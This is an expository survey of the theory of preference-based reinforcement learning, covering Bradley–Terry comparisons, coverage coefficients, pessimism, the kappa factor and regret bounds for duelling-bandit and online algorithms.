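# Theoretical guarantees for preference-based reinforcement learning with offline data

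## The problem and the quantities in the bounds

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner makes a sequence of decisions, each affecting the situation it faces next, and aims for a high total reward. In the textbook version, the learner sees the reward as a number. In preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), a judge, usually a person, instead picks the better of two behaviours, and the learner has to find a good way of acting from many such choices. This suits tasks where people recognise good behaviour more easily than they can score it. For example, a clinician may well know which of two courses of intensive care went better but have no sensible number for either. Developers also fine-tune language models this way, using annotators' choices between two answers to the same prompt, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

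Collecting new comparisons costs money, and trying out new behaviour in a hospital can harm patients. Offline learning therefore uses only a fixed dataset. A theoretical guarantee for this setting bounds, with high probability, how far the behaviour learned from N comparisons can fall short of the best available behaviour.

### States, trajectories and policies

The standard model is the finite-horizon Markov decision process, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full. An episode lasts $H$ steps, and $H$ is called the horizon. At step $h$ the learner is in state $s_h$ and takes action $a_h$. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the step, the current state and the action. The record of an episode, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H, a_H)$, is called a trajectory. Every trajectory has a true reward $r^*(\tau)$,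 usually the sum of per-step rewards, and in PbRL the learner never observes it.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. Its value is the expected reward of the trajectories it produces:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[r^*(\tau)].$$

When the reward is a sum over steps, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) also allows rewards defined on the whole trajectory, such as the quality of a text, and the optimal policy may then have to depend on the entire history.

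When H = 1, the model is a contextual bandit, where each episode has one state (the context) and one action. Much of the theory of RLHF is about this case, with the prompt as the context and the whole answer as a single action. If there is also only one context, the model is a multi-armed bandit, and its actions are called arms.

### What a comparison reveals

Nearly all the theory needs some assumption about how judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the judge prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

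$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(r^*(\tau_1) - r^*(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The link function here is the sigmoid σ, which turns a reward difference into a preference probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Preference probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards of the two trajectories. Adding 100 to the reward of every trajectory leaves these probabilities unchanged, so no amount of data can recover the absolute level of reward. In a contextual bandit the ambiguity is larger, because judges compare answers to the same prompt and the unknown constant can vary from prompt to prompt. This does not affect the choice of policy, because all policies face the same prompts and the constants cancel in the difference between their values.

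*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with unlimited data, comparisons of whole trajectories determine the step-by-step reward except for two kinds of change. The result applies to a version of the model with infinite trajectories and discounted rewards. The first kind of change alters the reward of transitions that no policy reaches. The second, called potential shaping, shifts reward between earlier and later steps so that the shifts along any trajectory add up to the same constant. Neither affects which policy is best.

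That result depends on the judge making mistakes, and on the mistakes following the Bradley–Terry formula. A 73% preference and a 95% preference imply different reward differences, whereas a judge who never errs reveals only an ordering. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, give an example with three outcomes, where the judge always prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. Action a leads to the first or the third with equal probability, and action b always leads to the second. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these judgements, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. Action b is worth 0 in both cases, but action a is worth −0.25 under the first set of rewards and 0.25 under the second, so error-free labels cannot determine which action is better, however many are collected. Wang and colleagues also prove that the learner has to know the link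 function, because the best policy can be impossible to determine with even two candidates for it.

In practice the learner has finitely many labels and fits a reward function to them, usually by maximum likelihood. The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the reward function in a chosen class that makes the observed preferences most probable. Most proofs assume realisability, meaning that the true reward lies in that class. The simplest class is linear, $r(\tau) = \langle \phi(\tau), \theta\rangle$, where the learner knows the d-dimensional feature vector $\phi(\tau)$ and estimates θ.

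### Who chooses the trajectories and who chooses the questions

Theorems about PbRL come from quite different settings, so the table sorts them by who makes two choices. A behaviour policy is the policy that generated the recorded trajectories, for example the one a hospital's doctors followed in their past decisions.

| Setting | Source of the trajectories | Source of the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
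| Offline | Behaviour policy, before learning starts | Whoever built the dataset |
| Active | Behaviour policy, before learning starts | The learner picks which pairs to ask about |
| Online | The learner runs its own policies | The learner asks as it goes |
| Hybrid | Behaviour policy first, the learner afterwards | The learner asks in the online phase; the dataset may already hold some labels |

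Zhan and colleagues work in the offline setting. Their dataset holds N independently drawn pairs of trajectories, with one label per pair. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) studies the active setting, where the recorded trajectories are fixed but the learner can ask a limited number of questions. The learner can also ask about trajectories simulated by a model of the environment fitted to the recorded data. Wang and colleagues, who study online learning, forbid this because people may find artificial examples hard to judge. Online learning with H = 1 is the duelling bandit, the oldest problem in the family.

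Hybrid methods, which combine offline data with online learning, are more recent. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from recorded expert demonstrations without rewards and adds online comparisons. Its bound on losses in the online phase goes to zero as the number of demonstrations grows. One chapter of *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) instead uses offline comparisons from a rater of unknown competence to warm-start a bandit algorithm.

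### Measures of success

The natural measure for an offline learner is the suboptimality gap, $J(\pi^\dagger) - J(\hat\pi)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^\dagger$ is the comparator, the policy one wants to match (usually the best policy $\pi^*$). Some papers on language models use a KL-regularised objective, which subtracts from each policy's value a penalty for deviating from a reference policy. Their gaps are not directly comparable with unregularised ones.

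An online learner acts while it is still learning, and its early mistakes may matter. Cumulative regret adds them up. If the learner uses policy $\pi_t$ in round t,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big).$$

Sample complexity is the number of trajectories a learner needs to bring the gap below ε, and query complexity is the number of preference labels it needs. In an offline dataset with one label per pair of trajectories, the two differ only by a factor of two. They can differ much more in other settings, such as a hospital that has a million recorded trajectories but only one afternoon of a clinician's time to label them. The offline bounds of Pace and colleagues therefore have one error term that shrinks with the number of labels and another that more labels do not reduce, which shrinks with the number of recorded transitions.

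Bounds on regret and bounds on sample complexity look unlike each other, but the first kind converts into the second. Suppose a learner's expected regret is at most $B\sqrt{T}$, where B depends on the size of the problem. After T rounds, pick one of the policies it used, uniformly at random. The expected gap of that policy is the average loss per round:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}(T)]}{T} \le \frac{B}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

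The average gap is at most $B/\sqrt{T}$, which is at most ε when $T \ge B^2/\varepsilon^2$, so √T regret is equivalent to a sample size that grows as 1/ε². With B = 10 and ε = 0.1, this requires 10,000 rounds, and halving ε raises the requirement to 40,000. Chen and colleagues apply Markov's inequality to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most $B/(\delta\sqrt{T})$.

Converting a bound on a policy's gap into a regret bound gives a weaker rate. Suppose a learner explores for n rounds, then commits to a policy with gap $1/\sqrt{n}$, and rewards are scaled so that each round adds at most 1 to the regret. Its regret over T rounds can reach $n + T/\sqrt{n}$. The best choice of n is of order $T^{2/3}$, which gives regret of the same order, worse than $\sqrt{T}$.

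These are all upper bounds, each for one algorithm. A minimax lower bound proves that no algorithm can do better than the bound on every problem in a stated class. Where the upper and lower bounds match, only constants and logarithmic factors can be improved.

### Coverage

An offline learner can't evaluate behaviour that its data never show. Concentrability coefficients measure how serious this is. Write $d^{\pi}$ for the frequencies under the comparator policy and $\mu$ for those in the data. State-action concentrability is the largest ratio over single steps,

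$$C_{sa} = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)},$$

and trajectory concentrability is the largest ratio over whole trajectories, $C_{tr} = \max_\tau d^{\pi}(\tau)/\mu(\tau)$.

Consider a process with a single state and two actions, left and right, at each of H steps. The comparator always goes left, and the behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 1/2. The per-step ratio for going left is therefore 2, so $C_{sa} = 2$ for any H. The trajectory made of H lefts has probability $2^{-H}$ in the data, so $C_{tr} = 2^H$, which is 1,024 for H = 10 and over a million for H = 20. Even at H = 10, a dataset of a thousand trajectories contains the comparator's trajectory only about once.

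$C_{sa}$ never exceeds $C_{tr}$. As Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) explain in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, the frequency of a state-action pair is a sum over all the trajectories that pass through it, and a ratio of two sums can't exceed the largest of the individual ratios. $C_{tr}$ can even be infinite when $C_{sa}$ is finite. Suppose H = 2 and the data contains only left-right and right-left, half each. Every action appears at every step, so $C_{sa}$ is still 2, but left-left never occurs, so $C_{tr}$ is infinite. Zhan and colleagues use datasets of this type in their proofs. Since judges compare whole trajectories, $C_{tr}$ looks like the natural quantity for PbRL, and much of the theory concerns whether it can be avoided. The question doesn't arise for contextual bandits, because the two coefficients are equal when there is only one step.

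Coverage also depends on how many policies the data must cover. If the behaviour policy instead goes left 99% of the time, $C_{sa}$ is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, for the comparator that always goes left, which is nearly perfect, but 100 for the policy that always goes right. A guarantee under single-policy coverage requires only the comparator's ratio to be small. All-policy coverage requires a small ratio for every policy in the class, so the ratio of 100 weakens the guarantee. Single-policy coverage is a far weaker assumption, and a more realistic one, since people who record data mostly try to act well. Chen and colleagues point out that when the coefficient is close to 1, the data are close to expert behaviour and plain imitation may be enough.

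### Pessimism

Under single-policy coverage, the greedy method, which estimates everything from the data and chooses whatever looks best, can fail even in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the data include rewards. Chen and colleagues show this with two arms, whose rewards average 1 and 0 with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The dataset has N − 1 observations of the good arm and one of the bad arm, so coverage of the good arm is almost perfect. Yet the single observation of the bad arm exceeds 1 about 16% of the time, and then the greedy method will usually choose that arm. More observations of the good arm don't fix this, because they don't improve the estimate for the bad one.

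The remedy is pessimism: judge each option by the worst value that is still plausible given the data. For bandits this means subtracting a margin from each average before comparing. If arm a appears $N_a$ times among A arms, the margin is

$$b_a = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4A/\delta)}{N_a}}.$$

With δ = 0.1 and a thousand observations of the good arm, the margin is about 0.09 for the good arm and about 2.96 for the bad arm. The bad arm now wins only if its one observation is about 3.9 or higher, which happens less than once in ten thousand tries.

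The proof is short enough to give, and most offline proofs in PbRL have the same skeleton. Let $\hat a$ be the arm with the highest pessimistic score and $a^*$ the best arm. With high probability every average lies within its margin of the truth, and then

$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \text{score}(\hat a) \;\ge\; \text{score}(a^*) \;\ge\; r(a^*) - 2b_{a^*}.$$

The first step holds because scores are underestimates, the second because the algorithm chose $\hat a$, and the third because the average for $a^*$ is off by at most one margin and the score subtracts another. So the gap is at most $2b_{a^*}$, which doesn't depend on how well the data cover the other arms and grows only logarithmically with their number. Since $a^*$ makes up a fraction 1/C of the data on average, where C is the single-policy coefficient, the learner needs on the order of C/ε² observations, and it doesn't have to know C.

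Online learners instead add the margin, which steers them towards options they know little about. They can do this because the next observation will correct their mistakes. For preference data, the pessimistic learner keeps a set of reward functions that fit the labels nearly as well as the MLE, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. Preferences don't identify the absolute level of reward, so Zhan and colleagues measure value relative to a reference distribution of trajectories.

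### The price of one-sided comparisons

The coefficient κ is specific to preference feedback. Labels give information about probabilities, which the learner must convert into reward differences. Where the link function is nearly flat, a tiny error in the probability becomes a large error in the reward difference. κ measures the worst case and equals one over the smallest slope of the link function on the range of possible differences, from −R to R.

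For the sigmoid the slope is $\sigma'(x) = \sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x)) = 1/(2 + e^{x} + e^{-x})$. It is smallest at the ends of the range, so

$$\kappa = 2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}.$$

| R | κ | How often the worse option wins at difference R | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 at difference R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 27% | about 500 |
| 5 | 150 | 0.67% | about 15,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.0045% | about 2.2 million |

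A strongly preferred option wins nearly every time, so the size of its advantage can be estimated only from its rare losses. The worse option wins 1.2 times in 10,000 at a difference of 9 and 0.45 times in 10,000 at a difference of 10. Distinguishing these two cases takes tens of thousands of labels, whereas distinguishing a difference of 0 from a difference of 1 (win rates of 50% and 73%) takes a few dozen. For large R, the judge is in effect the error-free judge of the three-outcome example, whose labels reveal the order of the options but not the sizes of the differences between them.

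The last column of the table follows from the variance of a yes-or-no label, which is exactly 1/κ when the reward difference is R. The frequency of wins in m labels then has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{\kappa m}$. Dividing by the slope, which is also 1/κ, gives a standard error of $\sqrt{\kappa/m}$ for the reward difference, so estimating it to accuracy ε takes about κ/ε² labels. Many published bounds are worse and contain κ². For instance, Wang and colleagues estimate a single difference with a number of labels of order κ²/ε², because their proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for the low variance of near-certain labels. At R = 10, κ² is about 485 million. Both κ and κ² describe the most lopsided pair possible, even if most pairs in a dataset are close. Several papers from 2024 onwards try to remove this factor.

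κ also makes it risky to compare bounds from different papers. In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward scale is a convention, and one can divide all rewards by H as long as one divides ε by H too. Under the Bradley–Terry model the scale has a meaning, since it fixes how often judges err, and rescaling the rewards without changing the link function describes a different judge. Wang and colleagues let each step contribute up to 1, so a trajectory of ten steps can have R = 10 and κ = 22,000. Jia and colleagues assume that the whole trajectory's reward lies between 0 and 1, which caps κ at 5.1 for any horizon. A bound with no visible κ may simply have assumed a judge who picks the worse of two trajectories at least 27% of the time.

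## Online learning from comparisons, 2009 to 2023

### Duelling bandits

The theory began with search engines. An engine can interleave the results of two ranking functions in one list and record whose results the user clicks. This gives one noisy comparison per query but never a score. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, turned this into a formal problem. In each round t the learner picks two options, $b_t$ and $b'_t$, and sees which one wins. It pays for both, since the user has to look at both:

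$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\big(\Pr(b^* \succ b_t) - \tfrac12\big) + \big(\Pr(b^* \succ b'_t) - \tfrac12\big)\Big],$$

where $b^*$ is the best option. Picking $b^*$ twice costs nothing but also teaches nothing, so the learner must accept some losses to find out which option $b^*$ is.

This regret is measured in win probability, not reward. In a bandit with Bradley–Terry preferences, an option whose reward is x below the best loses σ(x) − 1/2 in win probability, so the reward loss is between 4 and R/(σ(R) − 1/2) times the win-probability loss. The upper bound is 4.3 for R = 1 and 20 for R = 10.

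In Yue and Joachims's version, the options are points in a convex region of d-dimensional space, and a concave utility function determines which one wins. Their algorithm compares its current point with one at distance δ in a random direction, and takes a small step in that direction if the new point wins. The regret bound has one term of order $d\sqrt{T}/\delta$, because a single comparison of two nearby points gives little information about the slope of the utility, and one of order $\delta T$, because the learner keeps showing users points δ away from its current one. The best δ shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$. The number of rounds needed for an average loss of ε therefore grows as 1/ε⁴.

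Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, did much better for a finite set of K arms. They assumed that the arms have a true order and that the win probabilities satisfy two conditions. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the best of any three arms beats the worst by at least the margin in either of the other two pairings. Under the stochastic triangle inequality, that margin is at most the sum of the other two. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions.

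Their algorithm, Interleaved Filter, keeps one arm as the incumbent and compares it with each of the remaining arms in turn. It discards an arm once that arm is clearly worse than the incumbent. When an arm turns out clearly better, it becomes the new incumbent, and every arm that was trailing the old one goes too. The expected regret is

$$O\Big(\frac{K}{\varepsilon}\log T\Big),$$

where ε is the margin by which the best arm beats the second best, over and above 1/2. Roughly, detecting a margin of ε takes $\log T/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, each costs about ε, and the algorithm plays O(K) matches on average. Yue and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order.

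A knockout tournament would also find the best arm, but its regret can be far higher than Interleaved Filter's. Suppose two arms nearly always lose to the best one, and one of them beats the other 50.1% of the time. If the tournament pairs these two, it needs about a million comparisons to determine which is better, each with nearly the maximum regret. Interleaved Filter avoids this because it also compares the best arm with the incumbent in every pass, so the best arm soon replaces the incumbent.

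The regret bound is logarithmic only for a fixed margin ε, a condition that reappears in the faster rates from 2024 onwards. If every inferior arm trails by the same ε, regret is also at most 2εT, and the two bounds are equal at the worst-case ε, where both are of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$. Without a margin, regret should therefore grow at a √T rate. The bound also doesn't depend on κ.

### Posterior sampling for sequential problems

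When feedback compares whole trajectories, one label covers H decisions, and the learner has to infer which of them affected the preference, usually without knowing the transition probabilities. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) proved the first regret guarantee for this problem in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their setting is tabular, with finitely many states (S) and actions (A) and separate estimates for each state-action pair. Instead of the sigmoid, they use a linear link, where the preference probability is 1/2 plus the reward difference, so no two trajectories can differ in reward by more than 1/2.

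Dueling Posterior Sampling keeps a Bayesian posterior over the transition probabilities and the unknown rewards of the SA state-action pairs. In each round it draws two complete models from the posterior, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and receives a label for which trajectory was better. To assign credit, it regresses these labels on the differences between the two trajectories' visit counts. While the posterior is wide, the two draws differ a lot, so the learner explores. As the posterior narrows, both policies approach the optimum.

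The guarantee is a Bayesian regret, averaged over problems drawn from the prior, of $S\sqrt{2AN\log A}$ after N environment steps. In rounds, this is of order $S\sqrt{AHT\log A}$. The proof divides the squared loss of a round by the information that the round yields about which policy is optimal, and bounds this ratio by SA/2. There are at most $A^{SH}$ deterministic policies, so the learner can gain at most $SH\log A$ of information in total. Over T rounds the loss from one of the two policies is then at most

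$$\sqrt{\tfrac{SA}{2}\cdot SH\log A\cdot T}.$$

When the transitions are unknown, the bound on the ratio holds only in the limit, as the learner's model of them converges, so the result is asymptotic and gives no guarantee for any particular T. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that the time before the rate applies could be exponential in H.

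### Finite-time guarantees, and duels between policies

Xu and colleagues gave the first finite-time bounds. They treat the choice of an action in a given state as a duelling bandit and work backwards from the last step. In each state the candidates are "take action a, then follow the policy already learned for the later steps", and a bandit algorithm compares them. An error of ε/H per state adds up to at most ε over an episode. Finding the best of A actions to accuracy ε/H takes about $AH^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, so S states need

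$$O\Big(\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{S}{\delta}\Big)$$

comparisons, where no policy's value exceeds 1. The lower bound is of order $SA/\varepsilon^2$, so at most a factor of H² is left to gain.

The learner also has to reach each state before it can compare actions there. When no simulator is available, Xu and colleagues give the learner an artificial reward of 1 for arriving in the target state and use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to learn how to get there. This takes on the order of $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^3$ environment steps for small ε. A second version needs only $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ steps but $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, so it is preferable when labels are easy to obtain. The judge must be able to compare partial trajectories that start in the same state.

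The algorithm compares policies in duels, and its weak point is the assumption that the better policy wins more than half of its duels, by a margin proportional to the difference in value. Xu and colleagues show that this can fail even when judges never err. A policy that earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has ten times the value of a policy that always earns 0.01, yet it loses 90% of the comparisons. They also construct a case where three policies beat each other in a cycle. The assumption holds if preference probabilities are linear in the reward difference, as in Dueling Posterior Sampling.

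Choosing between policies by counting wins can fail when preferences between trajectories follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose one policy earns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so its value is 1, and another always earns 0.5. The first policy is better, but it wins a comparison with probability 0.1·σ(9.5) + 0.9·σ(−0.5), or about 44%, so a learner that counts wins will pick the second however many labels it has. Fitting a reward to individual trajectories avoids this problem, and most later work does this.

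### An optimistic algorithm for linear rewards

In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) fit such a reward, assuming Bradley–Terry preferences and a linear reward $\langle\phi(\tau), w^*\rangle$ whose features can describe the whole trajectory. The learner knows bounds B on the length of φ(τ) and W on the length of w\*. In the simpler version it also knows the transition probabilities, so it can compute the average features $\phi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\phi(\tau)]$ of any policy π without running it. The value of π is then $\langle\phi(\pi), w^*\rangle$, where only w\* is unknown.

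Write $\|x\|_M = \sqrt{x^\top M x}$. Each round has four steps.

1. Fit $w_t$ to all the labels so far by regularised maximum likelihood, restricted to vectors of length at most W.
2. Build a confidence ellipsoid around $w_t$. Let $x_\ell$ be the difference between the features of the two trajectories in round ℓ. The matrix $V_t = \kappa\lambda I + \sum_{\ell<t} x_\ell x_\ell^\top$, where λ is the strength of the regularisation, records which directions the learner has compared. With high probability $\|w^* - w_t\|_{V_t} \le 2\kappa\beta_t$ in every round, where $\beta_t$ is of order $\sqrt{d\log t}$. The ellipsoid is thin in directions with many comparisons and wide in the others.
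3. Keep every policy that might be optimal. A policy π stays in the plausible set $\Pi_t$ if, for every other policy π′,
$$\langle\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi'), w_t\rangle + \gamma\,\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}} \ge 0.$$
4. Run the two policies in $\Pi_t$ whose difference is most uncertain, meaning the pair that maximises $\|\phi(\pi^1)-\phi(\pi^2)\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}}$, and ask for a label.

The matrix $\bar V_t$ is like $V_t$ but uses the policies' average features instead of the sampled trajectories' features. A concentration argument shows that the two matrices are close enough that $\|w^* - w_t\|_{\bar V_t} \le \gamma$, with $\gamma$ of order $(\kappa + BW)\sqrt{d}$ up to logarithmic factors.

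The margin added in step 3 makes the algorithm optimistic. Step 4 is specific to comparisons. An optimistic learner with numerical rewards runs the single policy that looks best and learns about it, but a learner with comparisons has to run two policies and learns only about their difference, so running two similar policies would teach it almost nothing.

The regret bound follows from three observations. First, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ always stays in $\Pi_t$, because its true advantage over any $\pi'$ is at least zero and, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the estimate differs from it by at most the margin, $\gamma\|\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\pi')\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}}$.

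Next, let $u_t$ be the uncertainty of the pair that the learner runs. For any policy π in $\Pi_t$,

$$\langle\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\pi), w^*\rangle \;\le\; \langle\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\pi), w_t\rangle + \gamma\|\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\pi)\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}} \;\le\; 2\gamma\|\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\pi)\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}} \;\le\; 2\gamma u_t.$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz again. The second holds because π passed the test in step 3 against π\*. The third holds because the learner could have run π\* against π but chose a pair at least as uncertain. So each of the two policies loses at most $2\gamma u_t$.

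The last observation is that the learner can't stay uncertain for long. Each round multiplies the determinant of $\bar V_t$ by $1 + u_t^2$. With enough regularisation $u_t \le 1$, and then $u_t^2 \le 2\log(1+u_t^2)$, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^T u_t^2 \;\le\; 2\log\frac{\det \bar V_{T+1}}{\det \bar V_1} \;\le\; 2d\log\Big(1+\frac{TB}{d}\Big).$$

This is the elliptical potential bound. It grows only logarithmically in T because the determinant of a d × d matrix with bounded updates grows at most like $T^d$. In one dimension, with feature differences of 1, it amounts to $u_t \approx 1/\sqrt{t}$. The squares then add up to about log T and the $u_t$ themselves to about $2\sqrt{T}$. In general Cauchy–Schwarz gives $\sum u_t \le \sqrt{T\sum u_t^2}$, and averaging the losses of the two policies,

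$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) \;\le\; 2\gamma\sum_{t=1}^T u_t \;\le\; 2\gamma\sqrt{2dT\log(1+TB/d)} \;=\; \tilde O(\kappa d\sqrt{T}),$$

where the tilde hides logarithms and the last expression treats B and W as constants. One factor √d comes from the size of the ellipsoid and the other from the number of directions to explore. Lower bounds for linear bandits carry over and give $\Omega(d\sqrt{T})$, so the dependence on d and T is nearly optimal. The same can't be said of κ.

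The bound limits how fast regret grows with the number of rounds, but it is too loose to predict actual regret. With d = 10, B = W = 1 and δ = 0.1, it still exceeds the largest possible regret after ten million rounds.

The online guarantees contain no concentrability coefficient because the learner chooses which directions to compare. With a fixed dataset, the learner cannot choose comparisons in the uncertain directions, so $\|\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\pi)\|_{V^{-1}}$ may stay large, and a theorem has to assume that it doesn't.

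When the transitions are unknown, the learner computes average features in an estimated model and adds a second margin for each state-action pair, which shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. Pacchiano and colleagues prove regret of

$$\tilde O\big(\kappa d\sqrt{T} + H^2\sqrt{dSAT} + H^{3/2}S\sqrt{dAT}\big).$$

(Their abstract gives a different expression.) The first term comes from learning preferences, and the others come from learning a tabular environment. With the features, the method can handle many trajectories, but the state space still has to be small.

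### General function classes

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) removed that restriction in *Human-in-the-loop*. They assume only that the transition probabilities and the preference function, which gives the probability that one trajectory beats another, belong to known classes. A reward need not exist. The benchmark is a policy that wins at least half its duels against every other policy, and regret is the loss in win probability. As the 44% example shows, this policy may differ from the one with the highest expected reward.

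Their algorithm has the same four steps, but it uses least-squares fits instead of maximum likelihood and general confidence sets instead of ellipsoids. A general function class has no determinant, so the proof instead limits how often the learner can be uncertain with the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced for bandits. At scale α, this is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the values at earlier inputs never settle the value at the next one. Formally, for some α′ ≥ α, each input in the sequence has two functions in the class that differ by at least α′ on it, although their squared differences on all earlier inputs add up to at most α′². For linear functions of d features, the eluder dimension is about d, up to a logarithmic factor.

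Let $d_{\mathbb P}$ and $d_{\mathbb T}$ be the eluder dimensions for transitions and preferences. Let $\mathcal N_{\mathbb P}$ and $\mathcal N_{\mathbb T}$ be the covering numbers, which count how many functions it takes to approximate each class. The regret is

$$\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{d_{\mathbb P}HT\log\mathcal N_{\mathbb P}} + \sqrt{d_{\mathbb T}T\log\mathcal N_{\mathbb T}}\Big),$$

with no dependence on the number of states or actions. If both classes are linear, with $\tilde d_{\mathbb P}$ and $\tilde d_{\mathbb T}$ features, this becomes $\tilde d_{\mathbb P}\sqrt{HT} + \tilde d_{\mathbb T}\sqrt{T}$.

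This bound is smaller than $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$ only because it assumes that the preference probability itself is linear. For a sigmoid of a linear function, the eluder dimension in Chen and colleagues' analysis is of order $d r^2$, where $r$ is the ratio of the link's largest slope to its smallest, which is $\kappa/4$ for the sigmoid. The logarithm of the covering number contributes another factor of about $d$, so the second term is again of order $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$.

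For the linear case they also prove a lower bound of $\Omega(\tilde d_{\mathbb P}\sqrt{T} + \tilde d_{\mathbb T}\sqrt{T})$, which leaves a gap of √H in the first term. They suspect that the upper bound is loose. The proof starts from a problem in which the learner sees only one bit per trajectory, success or failure. Such a learner can run any PbRL algorithm by generating the comparisons itself, choosing the trajectory that succeeded and tossing a fair coin if both succeeded or both failed. The first trajectory then wins with probability $(1 + p_1 - p_2)/2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success probabilities. An algorithm that learned very fast from comparisons would therefore also learn very fast from single bits, which a standard argument rules out.

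### Algorithms that a computer can run

Neither Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm nor Chen and colleagues' is practical, even for small tabular problems, because the test in step 3 compares each policy with every other. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps there are $2^{100}$ deterministic policies, and both papers allow policies that depend on the whole history, of which there are far more. Ordinary reinforcement learning handles this many policies with dynamic programming, which works backwards one step at a time and needs an objective that is a sum over steps. The uncertainty $\|\phi(\pi^1)-\phi(\pi^2)\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}}$ is instead the length of a summed vector. Contributions from different steps can cancel, so the best choice at one step depends on the choices at all the others.

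Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, got around this by replacing the margin with random noise. They work with linear Markov decision processes, where the per-step reward and the transition probabilities are both linear in d known features of the state and action. Each round, their algorithm fits a reward vector by maximum likelihood and draws a random vector around it, spread more widely in directions the data cover poorly. This random vector still assigns a reward to each step, so the algorithm can use dynamic programming. The algorithm adds similar noise to its estimates of future value and caps those estimates where data are scarce. The noise occasionally makes a neglected policy look good enough for the learner to try it.

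The second policy in each comparison is the one from the previous round. Its total regret is the same as the first policy's, shifted by one round, so the proof has to bound only one of them. Wu and Sun remark that this is also better than drawing both trajectories from the current policy, because those comparisons become less informative as the policy becomes more deterministic.

Wu and Sun also reduce the number of labels needed. Their algorithm computes how much two reward vectors, drawn at random from the current distribution, are expected to differ on the reward gap between the two trajectories. It queries the judge only if this expected difference exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer queries but more regret, and Wu and Sun prove that the trade-off is near-optimal. No earlier preference-based algorithm had both sublinear worst-case regret and polynomial running time, even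 in the tabular case. The bounds are polynomial in κ, but each step can contribute up to 1 to the reward in their setting, so κ is of order $e^H$ and the guarantee is still exponential in the horizon.

The algorithm proposed for nonlinear classes samples whole models from a posterior, as Dueling Posterior Sampling does. It has a finite-time Bayesian regret bound, but running it requires a subroutine that can produce those posteriors.

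### Turning comparisons back into rewards

All these algorithms build preferences into the learner, whereas Wang and colleagues leave an existing reward-based algorithm unchanged and supply it with estimated rewards. Their method fixes one reference trajectory $\tau_0$. When the base algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, the method collects $m$ comparisons between $\tau$ and $\tau_0$ and computes the fraction $\hat p$ that $\tau$ wins. Then $\sigma^{-1}(\hat p)$ estimates $r^*(\tau) - r^*(\tau_0)$. The unknown constant $r^*(\tau_0)$ is harmless because it is the same for every $\tau$.

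To avoid asking m questions about every trajectory, the learner keeps the set of reward functions consistent with the earlier answers. If these functions nearly agree about τ, it uses their prediction, and otherwise it asks the m questions. The eluder dimension $d_R$ of the reward class limits how many times the functions can disagree by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon_0$. The squared errors of up to $d_R$ estimates must sum to less than $\varepsilon_0^2$, so each estimate needs about $d_R\kappa^2/\varepsilon_0^2$ labels, and the total is of order $d_R^2\kappa^2/\varepsilon_0^2$. This total grows with the number of episodes only through logarithms and the choice of $\varepsilon_0$.

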